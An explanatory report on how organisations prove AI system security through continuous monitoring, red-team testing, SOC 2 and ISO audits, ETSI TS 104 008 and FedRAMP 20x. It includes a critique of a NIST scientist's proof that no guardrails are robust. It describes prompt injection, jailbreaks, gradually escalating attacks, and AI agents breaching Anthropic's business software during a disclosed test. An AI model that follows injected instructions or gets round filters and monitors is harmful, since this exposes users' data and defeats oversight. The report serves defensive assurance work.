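# Continuous monitoring and third-party verification of AI system security

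## What AI system security covers and who needs proof of it

AI system security is the protection of an AI system, and of the organisation that runs it, against people who try to steal, tamper with or misuse the system. An organisation can show that this protection works through continuous monitoring, in which it keeps collecting records of how its safeguards perform, and third-party verification, in which an outsider checks those records or runs separate tests. Both matter because the seller of an AI product usually knows far more about its defences than the buyer does, and because the product keeps changing after the sale.

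Security posture means how well a system and the organisation running it can resist, detect and recover from attack at a given time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, defines the term similarly in its glossary, to include people, hardware, software and policies, as well as the ability to react as the situation changes. A company with a well-defended model has a weaker security posture if nobody is on call at night.

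A control is a technical or organisational safeguard meant to reduce a stated risk. A program that stops a chatbot from printing card numbers is a control, and so is a rule that two employees must approve any access to the model's files. Some controls act only after an attack has begun; NIST counts detection, recovery and correction as protective measures, along with prevention. Evidence is a record that helps show whether a control exists and works, such as a test result, log or configuration file. Continuous monitoring is the repeated, largely automated collection and checking of evidence, on a schedule and after changes. A third-party reviewer is an outside auditor, evaluator, customer or regulator who checks an organisation's claims.

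### The parts of an AI system

A support chatbot has several parts, often controlled by different companies, though it looks like a single program to users. An attacker needs a weakness in only one of those parts.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns input into output. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of these numbers, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious material in a model's training data, which changes how the model behaves.

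The company that operates the system adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives with each user's message. It usually also adds filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. Jailbreaking means wording requests to get answers that the model's training, the system prompt or the filters should have prevented.

Many systems also fetch documents, web pages or database entries to answer a question. This retrieved data exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model will process and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The harm depends largely on the model's tools, which are functions that let it act on other software. A model without tools can give a wrong answer, but one with tools can also send an email, change an account or make a payment.

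The code behind the tools has its own flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that researchers at the firm Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol. This is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems, which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In controlled experiments, the researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. The five flaws that Alt Security had made public had fixes, but many of those it had disclosed privately still did not. The flaws were in connecting software that other companies had written and that businesses were already installing. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

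Finally, serving software loads the model's weights onto machines, sends each request to one of them and returns the answer. A fault in this software can show one customer's conversation to another customer, even if the model itself behaves well.

Standards bodies now treat these parts as things to protect separately. NIST is preparing AI versions of its general catalogue of controls. These versions name training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components, and deal separately with assistants and with agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). The European telecommunications standards institute ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard treats AI as a distinct category of technology, with risks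 that arise from data pipelines, model behaviour and the operating environment.

### Ordinary business software

A list of AI components can still omit software that gives attackers access to a company's systems. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup that four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded some months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, of the kind any sizeable company runs, and did not go through Anthropic's model, Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts, and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced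 models. The test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which allows outside researchers to probe the company's systems and report what they find.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its gravity. It said that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems and had never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and not disclosing all of its testing. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a product that Anthropic used. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Cathedral maintained that it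 had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. When Chowdhary wrote, nobody had independently settled the dispute or named the vendors whose software was at fault.

The two accounts agree on the route of the intrusion, which is what matters for security posture. If Anthropic is right that its own software held for days, a truthful report on that software would have given no warning of the intrusion, which makes the case even clearer. A breach of the business systems can also put the weights at risk, even though they are stored elsewhere, because staff messages and pay records can help an attacker impersonate or pressure an employee who has access to the weights.

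*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the mistake of judging the whole from a part an abstraction error. It recommends that auditors examine a developer's digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together, and notes that even a model the company has never released can cause harm. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI systems and would gain from more demand for such work, but the Cathedral intrusion supports their argument on this point.

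### Who asks for proof, and what they decide with it

A customer wants evidence to decide whether to buy a product and, afterwards, which data and tools to connect to it. The customer faces the second decision again whenever the product gains a feature. An insurer decides whether to cover losses from AI at all, at what price and with which exclusions. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions. A regulator decides whether a company has met a legal duty and, if not, how to respond. Investors ask similar questions before they invest.

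A company's own board also needs proof. Directors are formally insiders, but most know only what staff tell them about a filter or an access log. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) lists reducing, rejecting, transferring and accepting a risk as the choices an organisation has once it has the data. Buying insurance transfers risk, so the board's choice may depend on whether the insurer finds the same evidence convincing.

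These readers do not all see the same material. Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while everyone else receives a summary or a redacted version. Restricting the full report is reasonable because a detailed account of a system's defences is also useful to an attacker, but it leaves customers with less information when they decide whether to hand over data.

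Many customers could not interpret the full report anyway, and a market has grown up to do it for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024, and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI were reduced. However, developers and deployers of AI can assure their own systems, and specialist third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

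### Design, operation and record

Whether an AI system is secure is too broad a question to answer with evidence, so it helps to assess one control at a time. An assessor can check whether the control is well designed, whether it works, and whether the record of it is true. A control can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

A filter that scans a support agent's replies for card numbers is poorly designed if the agent can also send email, because the filter never checks the emails. Extending the filter to email fixes the design, but the control still does not work for a tenth of conversations if one server in ten is running last month's configuration with the filter off. The firm might then fix those servers and send its customer a test result showing no failures. If the test ran on a laboratory copy with stricter settings than the live service, the result is accurate about the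 copy but misleading about the product.

Dempsey and colleagues ask whether an organisation has implemented a control according to its security plan and whether the plan is adequate to the threats. They also borrow a test from another NIST guide, that a control should be "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The test does not check whether the records are true. That omission is reasonable when officials read their own agency's data, but much less so when a seller supplies the data to a buyer. Brundage and colleagues, who write for outside readers, grade audits partly by how far the auditor has to take the company's word, and they concede that an audit good enough to rule out serious deception is not yet feasible.

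The Cathedral dispute depends on the same point. Tangermann quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The spokesperson is claiming that a detection control worked, but "some" doesn't specify how much the monitoring missed or for how long. To find out, a reviewer would need Anthropic's timestamped alert log, Cathedral's log of what its agents did, and reason to trust both.

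### Where continuous monitoring comes from

Accountants developed continuous monitoring before security engineers did. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, reprinted from 1991) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the company's internal auditors. Traditional audits did not suit the large, paperless systems these auditors faced, which processed transactions in real time.

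In the system described in *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996), a data network carried copies of key management reports to a separate audit workstation. Software there extracted the figures, stored them in a database and compared them with set standards. A figure outside its standard raised an alarm. Other rules checked related figures against each other. In a billing system, the dollars billed should equal the value of invoices received, minus the value of records that failed data checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back. To use invented figures, if $1,000,000 of invoices arrive, $20,000 fail the checks and the value held back grows by $5,000, the system should bill $975,000. If it bills $940,000, someone has to account for the missing $35,000. Minor alarms concerned the auditing system itself, and the most serious went to top management.

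With this method, tests that auditors would normally perform once a year ran every day, and the auditors stepped in only when something looked wrong. The method was more expensive to start, and Vasarhelyi doubted that most organisations had the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds. The workstation was independent of the billing system, but the reports it checked came from that system, so false figures that were consistent with one another could pass every rule. A later phase was to place audit modules inside the audited system, which would intrude on it.

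The US government adopted continuous monitoring for its own computer systems. According to Dempsey and colleagues, a 1997 White House budget office circular required agencies to review their security controls and ensure that changes to a system did not significantly affect its security. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 called for assessments as often as the risk warranted and at least once a year. By 2011 the budget office was asking for monitoring frequent enough to support ongoing decisions, and that September NIST published its monitoring guide, Special Publication 800-137.

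In the guide, "continuous" means only that an organisation assesses its controls often enough to support decisions about risk. Data collection always happens at discrete intervals, and an hourly check may be too slow for one control while a yearly check is enough for another. The guide encourages automation but warns that much of the work is hard to automate, and it still requires regular assessment of the controls that no tool can check.

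### The support agent and the bank

The following sections illustrate these ideas with an invented example. A software firm sells a customer-support agent that runs on a large language model. Another company, the model provider, hosts the model on its own machines and charges for each request. A bank wants to put the agent on its website to answer account holders' questions, look up their records, open complaint tickets and refund small fees. Before signing, the bank asks the firm for proof that the agent is secure.

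| Part | Who can change it | What the bank can observe unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model provider | The agent's answers |
| Serving software | Model provider | Speed and outages |
| System prompt | Firm | The agent's answers |
| Filters | Provider and firm, each its own | Refusals, without the reason for them |
| Tools | Firm | Requests that reach the bank's systems |
| Retrieved data | Bank, and customers who write messages | Nearly all of it |
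| Business systems | Each company and its software vendors | Only its own |

The firm cannot provide evidence for everything the bank is asking about. It can show its system prompt and filters, but it has never seen the model's weights, and it learns of a change to the model when the provider announces one or when the agent starts to behave differently. The firm therefore needs proof from the provider, just as the bank needs proof from the firm. The firm first sends the bank a written security policy and the report of a red-team test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

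## Why policy documents and single tests go out of date

The bank wants to use the firm's written policy and red-team report to determine whether a customer could talk the agent into revealing another account holder's records. The firm's control against this is a filter that screens each incoming message and blocks such attempts.

### Three kinds of proof for one filter

The bank learns from the policy that every customer message must pass through the filter, that the firm's head of platform security is responsible for the filter, and that no more than 2% of the attacks in the firm's standard test should succeed, but it does not learn whether the filter is on.

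The red-team report is more informative. Over five days in March, testers sent the agent 400 attack messages, and six of them returned someone else's records. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal, was therefore 1.5%. But the test was a point-in-time audit, so its conclusion describes the system only on one date or in one test window. In April the model provider moved the agent to a newer model, which was a material change, meaning one large enough that earlier results may no longer hold. In May someone published a wording that gets past filters of this type. The report is still accurate for March, but it may not describe the agent after these changes.

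The firm could also keep a running record. Its software would log each server's filter version and whether the filter was on, and would repeat the same 400 attacks every night. If the success rate rose to 9% the night after the provider changed the model, the firm would know the next morning and have a likely cause. However, the May wording would not affect the results until someone added it to the test. The firm also writes the record itself, so the bank has to trust it or find a way to check it.

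| Proof | What the bank learns | What it still does not know | How long the proof holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the firm intends, for which systems, and who is responsible | Whether anyone follows it | Until the firm changes its intentions |
| Dated test report | How one version fared against one set of attacks | How later versions and other attacks would fare | Until the next material change |
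| Running record | Whether the filter is on, and how it fares against a repeated set of attacks | How attacks outside the set would fare, and whether the record is true | Until the next check is due |

The bank still needs the policy. It sets the 2% limit, without which the bank can't judge whether a result of 1.5% is a pass. The bank also needs the policy's statement of scope to tell whether a server missing from the log is a gap or belongs to another product. Finally, the policy assigns someone to respond to alarms at night, which are of little use otherwise.

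A good policy would contain more than the firm's does. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend that a policy set an acceptable rate for each kind of error, describe the users and attackers assumed in setting that rate, and name who will review the mistakes. The firm's 2% limit applies to a standard test, so the bank should ask who chose the test's attacks.

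### SOC 2 reports

Many companies offer customers an accountant's report as well as their own documents. In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 examination, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The accountant then gives an auditor's opinion, which is a signed conclusion about the company's claims.

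In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the company has described its system accurately and designed its controls suitably, as of a specified date. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains that a Type 2 examination also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period. A Type 1 auditor might read the filter's settings and conclude that it should catch the attacks the firm has in mind, while a Type 2 auditor would also look for evidence that it was running throughout the period. A Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, so a customer can see what the opinion is based on, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by Blanco and Best on the cybersecurity of health benefit plans.

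A Type 2 SOC 2 audit covers a longer period than a red-team test, but that period also ends. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on a cloud-hosting company in Manchester, covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. The auditor signed it on 13 October 2025, when its newest evidence was ten weeks old. KPMG gives 30 to 45 days after the period ends as the usual target for issuing a report. The auditor also warned against applying the conclusions to the future, because conditions may change and staff may stop following procedures.

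The ANS report also has a gap that would matter to the bank. ANS uses Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the auditor did not examine Microsoft's controls. In concluding that ANS met its commitments, the auditor assumed that those controls worked and that ANS's customers met their own responsibilities. According to the appendix to Blanco and Best's statement, a company can choose whether to include such a supplier in the examination. If the support firm left out its model provider, the bank would receive a favourable opinion that covered neither the model's weights nor the software serving it.

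The company also chooses the period, the services and the categories of criteria, and lists the controls that the auditor will test. It could therefore get a favourable opinion even if it left its prompt-injection filter off the list. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* describes changes to the criteria that would cover AI, but these are still forthcoming. The quality of a report also depends on the auditor's work, and a notice on the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page mentions an inquiry into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services.

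The length of an audit period affects how recent a customer's evidence is. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, one Type 2 report covers January to June 2025 and the next covers July 2025 to June 2026, because the company moved from six-month to twelve-month periods. OpenAI presented this as standard practice, and a full year is a harder test of whether staff keep a control going. There is no gap between the two periods. But a customer who asked for the latest report in June 2026 would have received evidence that ended almost a year earlier.

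Audit scope can differ even between one company's products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its eight listed enterprise products are in scope for each of three audit programmes. In July 2026, six were in scope for all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents much like the one the bank is buying, were each in scope for two.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

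The firm might instead show the bank a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it, within the scope written on the certificate.

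The certificate does not establish that a particular model or filter resists attack. A certified firm should have a procedure for assessing the provider's new model in April and someone responsible for carrying it out, but the bank would still need a test result to know whether the agent was safe afterwards. The firm could keep its certificate even if the agent failed the test, provided it recorded the problem and dealt with it as the standard requires.

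Certificates for ISO management systems normally run for three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between. OpenAI describes its certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, as a record that it operates a management system conforming to the standard. Newer schemes such as FedRAMP 20x, for cloud services sold to the US government, and ETSI TS 104 008, for AI systems, rely more on repeated automated checks.

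### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

It is hard to study whether certification or continuous monitoring goes with fewer breaches. Companies that pay for certification may be richer and better staffed, and might have had fewer breaches anyway. Companies that monitor their systems closely find breaches that others miss, which makes their record look worse. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after some of them adopted the practice, and count breaches in a way that did not depend on the companies' own ability to detect them.

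The organisations that recommend these practices do not offer such a comparison. KPMG, which sells SOC 2 examinations, associates them with trust and a better security posture but gives no breach rates. NIST gives none either in its June 2026 announcement recommending continuous monitoring for AI systems.

Organisations can fall far short of written requirements, as figures from American health care show. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites a government audit report from 2016 to 2017 on organisations subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The report found that 86% had failed to carry out an in-depth risk analysis and 94% did not meet expectations for managing risk. These figures are a good reason to ask for evidence beyond a policy, but they predate today's AI products and do not show whether the few organisations that complied had fewer breaches.

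### Vassilev's theorem

NIST based its case for monitoring on a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. Vassilev told NIST it shows there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails here are the policies, filters and monitoring that restrict what an AI system does. An adversarial prompt is an input written to get past them.

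*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) starts with a policy, Π, that separates the prompts a system should process from those it should block. The set of prompts to block, Γ, is infinite if prompts can have any length, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless request and an instruction to ignore it.

The proof models the guardrails as a checker, C, a program that takes a statement T and a candidate proof p and returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the program can verify. By Theorem 2, for every checker there is a true statement T that it can never confirm, meaning C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p. Theorem 3 extends this to real systems, which have a finite context window (a limit on how much text the model can take in at once). Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

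The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) had already compared retraining a model on known attacks to adding rules to such a set, which always leaves a new statement unprovable.

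Vassilev takes T to be the statement that every program that outputs a prompt x is longer than n bits. There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

We can now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. When C accepts a proof that some x needs a program longer than n bits, the program outputs x and stops. Suppose that n is one million and that the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits. Writing down n takes about 20 more, for a total of about 10,020 bits. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So the program never stops, and C never accepts a proof of T for any x, even though T is true for infinitely many x.

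### What the conclusion still needs

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter does not need to know that length to decide whether a prompt breaks the policy. Suppose a customer asks for a neighbour's bank balance and adds a million random digits. Almost certainly, no short program outputs this message, though the checker in the example could never prove it. A filter could still block the message after reading the first line. Before the proof, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of T, that the policy deems prompt x unacceptable, but the proof does not use it.

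The proof also assumes a way to recognise forbidden prompts, because its program has to go through every member of Γ up to a given length. Anyone with such a method could use it as the filter.

Theorem 3 has further problems. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt that fits in the window, T is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker does not accept T, but a false T is not an example of a truth that can't be proved. A finite window also allows only finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Vassilev rightly notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt, but the theorem isn't needed to establish that practical limit.

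A filter that blocks everything is also a counterexample to the claim that no guardrails are robust. It is useless, but it lets no adversarial prompt through. To establish the claim, one must therefore require that the filter pass legitimate messages and prove that no algorithm can separate these from forbidden ones.

Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free output filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. For example, a ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action is undecidable.

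The paper acknowledges that its theorem counts errors without measuring how often they occur in use. The theorem also does not apply to outputs of limited length, for which a perfect filter always exists in principle, though it may be impractical to run. The paper cites work by Ball and colleagues showing, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters need not exist even where perfect ones do.

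In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that a statement about a program's compliance can be true but unprovable under a sound rulebook. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper approves a program only if the rulebook yields a finite, checkable proof that the program will never perform a forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a proof of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A rulebook that certified this program would therefore certify an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never certifies it, so the program never performs the operation, and the gatekeeper fails to approve a safe program.

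Pérez-Acle establishes that no rulebook can approve every safe program an agent might write while approving no unsafe ones, but this does not supply the step that Vassilev's conclusion needs. The gatekeeper errs by withholding approval from something harmless, whereas a jailbreak lets something harmful in. The result also does not cover messages in ordinary language, and it concerns programs with no limit on their running time. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can always reach the right answer, although for some programs this takes about as long as running them to the limit.

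### Adapting attackers and changing systems

Even without these theorems, there is a practical reason to monitor, because an unchanged filter can become less effective as attackers learn. Vassilev describes attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, building on the model's own replies, and others that draw a forbidden word in keyboard symbols. If the 400 test messages from March were all single requests in plain English, they would be little help in judging how well the filter stops either kind of attack.

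In Amer and colleagues' formula, the expected loss per use of the system is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attack succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss a success causes. Suppose the bank's agent has a million conversations a year, one in 10,000 is with an attacker, and each leaked record costs $2,000. At the 1.5% success rate measured in March, the expected loss is $3,000 a year. If the wording published in May raises the success rate to 50%, the expected loss rises to $100,000 a year. The filter's performance on ordinary customers' messages could stay the same.

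Pérez-Acle's simulations show a similar difference between ordinary and hostile inputs. Running each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe program whose status was known. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat each of eight gatekeepers, only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the entire time limit was right. Inputs from an attacker who can study a filter are more like these purpose-built programs than like the random ones.

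The firm can avoid much of this contest by putting the control in the agent's tools. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can block it. For example, the tool that looks up customer records could reject any account number that does not belong to the person logged in, however an attacker words the message.

Even this rule needs monitoring, because people change the software around it. In June an engineer might add support for joint accounts and accidentally let any customer open any record. Neither the policy nor the March report would reveal the mistake, but a nightly check that requested a stranger's record would find it within a day.

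NIST sensibly recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update guardrails to counter the attacks found, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. A company can estimate how close it is to that goal by recording how long its own testers take to find a working attack, and whether that time is rising or falling.

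## How requirements become repeated automated checks

The support firm can run its 400 attacks every night only because someone has already decided which attacks to use, what counts as a success and that 2% is the limit. Contracts and laws rarely specify these details. The bank's contract might require the agent to keep account holders' data confidential, which is too broad for a program to check directly. A European specification for AI systems and a US scheme for cloud services both describe how to turn broad requirements into checks that software can repeat.

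### The assessment cycle in ETSI TS 104 008

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes a cycle that produces a conformity status, a current record of whether a system meets a stated requirement. The EU AI Act does not require this method, but ETSI expects future European standards to call for some kind of continuous assessment.

The cycle depends on earlier work called scoping. The organisation gathers every requirement that applies to the system into one document, from laws, standards, customers' demands and its own policies. If two requirements conflict, the law comes first, followed by European standards written to support it, then industry practice and finally internal policy. A source qualifies only if the organisation can derive measurements from it.

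The organisation then translates this document into instructions for software. It names the quality dimensions, or broad properties of the system, that it will assess. These must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and avoidance of unwanted bias. It lists the risks under each dimension and writes at least one requirement or countermeasure for each risk. Every requirement needs a metric with a unit and a stated frequency of checking. The organisation must justify any pass mark by how and where it intends to use the system. It also records how it takes the measurement, how long it keeps the results and how much they vary between runs, which matters for language models because they can answer the same question differently each time.

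These decisions go into a machine-readable file, from which the assessment software takes its settings directly. The people who will rely on the results both review and approve the file at the start, and do so again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

From then on, the software collects logs, model files and samples of output, calculates each metric and compares it with its threshold. If the results are within the thresholds, the organisation issues a conformity status; otherwise, it must revoke or adjust the status. It stores the measurements, comparisons and reports in encrypted, searchable form and links each one to the cycle that produced it. When a check fails, the next cycle shows whether the repair worked.

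Some triggers for a new cycle are planned, such as a scheduled date or a software update. Others are events, such as a security anomaly, a drop in performance, or data drift, where live data no longer resembles the training data. Deploying a new model always triggers an assessment. The support firm would therefore have had to retest its filter when the provider changed the model in April, without waiting for the next scheduled check.

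If an organisation decides to accept a risk, that risk drops out of the assessment, so a system can have a clean status despite a serious weakness that its owner has accepted. The bank should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks along with the results. One company's file can also query a supplier's assessment, so the firm could include the model provider's current status in its own assessment and give the bank some evidence about the weights and serving software. The provider would have to offer an interface for such queries, and the evidence would still consist of the provider's claims about itself.

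### Auditee and auditing party

ETSI calls the organisation under assessment the auditee. The auditing party judges whether the evidence demonstrates conformity. On the self-assessment path, one organisation plays both roles, reviewing its own report and recording its own status. On the third-party path, the auditee gives the report and the underlying evidence to an independent body, which reaches its own conclusion. On the certification path, an accredited certification body examines the evidence and issues, refuses or revokes a certificate.

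A certification body could also connect its software to the auditee's stream of results and renew or revoke the certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". Under this arrangement, the provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the rules impartially and correctly.

On all three paths, the auditee chooses the metrics and runs the measurements. An outside auditor can reject the choice of metrics but normally works from the auditee's own data. An automatic connection shortens the delay between a failed check and the loss of a certificate, but it transmits false results just as quickly.

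### Personal data in a ticket assistant

ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company, ACME Support Solutions, whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for human staff. The company worries that names, email addresses or phone numbers will end up in the summaries or the system's logs. The table compares ACME's choices with those the support firm might make for its filter.

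| Step | ACME's ticket assistant | The support firm's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | EU AI Act and EU data protection law | The bank's contract |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability | Cybersecurity |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs | No customer obtains another's record |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data | Attack success rate |
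| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 2% |
| Measurement | Scan of logs and sampled outputs | 400 attack messages |
| Frequency | Weekly and at every deployment | Nightly and at every deployment |

ACME's scan uses a language model component to recognise names and searches for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. In the sample report, which covers 1 July to 1 August 2025, the scan detected personal data in 0.3% of cases. This was below the threshold, so the software recorded a pass and listed the system as conformant.

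The requirement allows no personal data, but the threshold allows one case in 200. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is impractical because scanners raise false alarms. Scanners also miss leaks. Suppose ACME's system produces 200,000 outputs and log entries in the month and the scan flags 600 of them, or 0.3%, so the system passes. If every alarm is correct but the scanner catches only half of the leaks, there were 1,200 leaks, or 0.6%, and the system should have failed. ACME needs to know the scanner's false-alarm and miss rates to interpret the result, and the sample report gives neither.

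The single monthly figure could also hide a bad week. With equal traffic in four weeks, detection rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.9% average 0.3%. ACME is supposed to check weekly, so a careful reader would ask for the weekly figures, and fairly soon, because ACME keeps this evidence for only 180 days. An auditor who arrived at the end of a twelve-month SOC 2 period might find the raw evidence for the first half of the year gone.

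In ETSI's other example, a retailer's forecasting model fails a check because its index of data drift reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The software changes the status to "non-conformant (temporary)" on 7 August and records a plan to retrain the model by 15 August. The model apparently keeps running in the meantime. That may be reasonable for sales forecasts, but the bank's contract should specify whether the firm would switch off the bank's agent if it failed its nightly test.

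### FedRAMP 20x

ETSI lets each organisation choose its own metrics. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which US agencies have used since 2011 to approve cloud services, gives every provider the same list of security capabilities to demonstrate.

Under the older process, Rev5, a provider writes a security plan explaining how it implements each control in a NIST catalogue. The plan is often 800 to 1,000 pages or more, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025). An independent assessor audits the controls, an agency authorises the service, and further assessments follow every year.

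In March 2025, FedRAMP launched a new process, 20x, which replaces these control narratives with Key Security Indicators. Each indicator is a capability that the service must have, and the provider decides how to demonstrate it. For example, providers must limit the network traffic into and out of all their resources. Instead of describing its firewall policy over several pages, as it might have before, a provider can run a program every hour that checks each machine's settings and reports any machine without traffic limits.

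The first pilot used seven indicators, which Teuscher reports contained 51 narrower validations. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* later counted 63 indicators in 12 themes. FedRAMP has since removed ten indicators about its own procedures, such as how to report incidents or notify it of significant changes, and made them ordinary certification rules.

Much of the evidence has to be machine-readable. Where a rule calls for it, FedRAMP (2026) requires providers to supply JSON documents that are valid against a schema. JSON is a text format that labels each value, and a schema lists the labels a document needs and the kind of value each may have. An agency's software can then compare today's document with yesterday's, or one provider's with another's. The schema check can detect a missing date or a word where a number belongs, but not an inaccurate value, such as "true"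 for a firewall that is off.

At the start of the pilot, FedRAMP aimed for more than 80% of requirements to be validated automatically. The rules it issued in June 2026 are less exact about the share. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) refers to validating the majority of security measures automatically. Some indicators will probably always need a person's judgment, so a provider's report of 100% automation would deserve some suspicion.

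### The pilots and the timetable

Teuscher led several submissions in the first pilot, in the spring and summer of 2025, and wrote a field study about them. The team needed only one or two full-time engineers. They gathered most of their evidence through programming interfaces, showed it on live dashboards, and reused material from earlier audits. They also saved work through early design decisions, such as running a vulnerability scanner without a conventional server so that they did not have to maintain and document an operating system.

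Teuscher found that a provider could report partial compliance with an indicator without failing, because the aim was an accurate and current picture of risk. Providers therefore have less reason to conceal weaknesses, but buyers have to check the status of each indicator as well as the certificate.

The study is useful mainly as a description of the work involved. Teuscher was a participant and had previously worked for a compliance software vendor. The study does not compare costs with those of a comparable Rev5 application, or examine whether the automated checks found weaknesses that an annual audit would have missed. The small team benefited from AI tools and from audits the company had already paid for, so a company starting from nothing would probably need more people.

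A second pilot, for moderately sensitive systems, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorised a first group of at most three providers on 6 March and six more by 27 April. Reviews went faster when providers defined in advance what would count as a failed check and when the assessor had read the code that ran the check. FedRAMP also noted that assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. This is a serious gap because two services could hold the same certification after very different amounts of scrutiny.

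The scheme now has four classes, A to D. FedRAMP (2026) describes Class B as an updated version of the old Low level and Class C as the replacement for Moderate. Class D corresponds to High. Class A is the entry point for providers that would previously have sought a preliminary "FedRAMP Ready" listing. The dates below come mostly from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

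| Date | Change |
|---|---|
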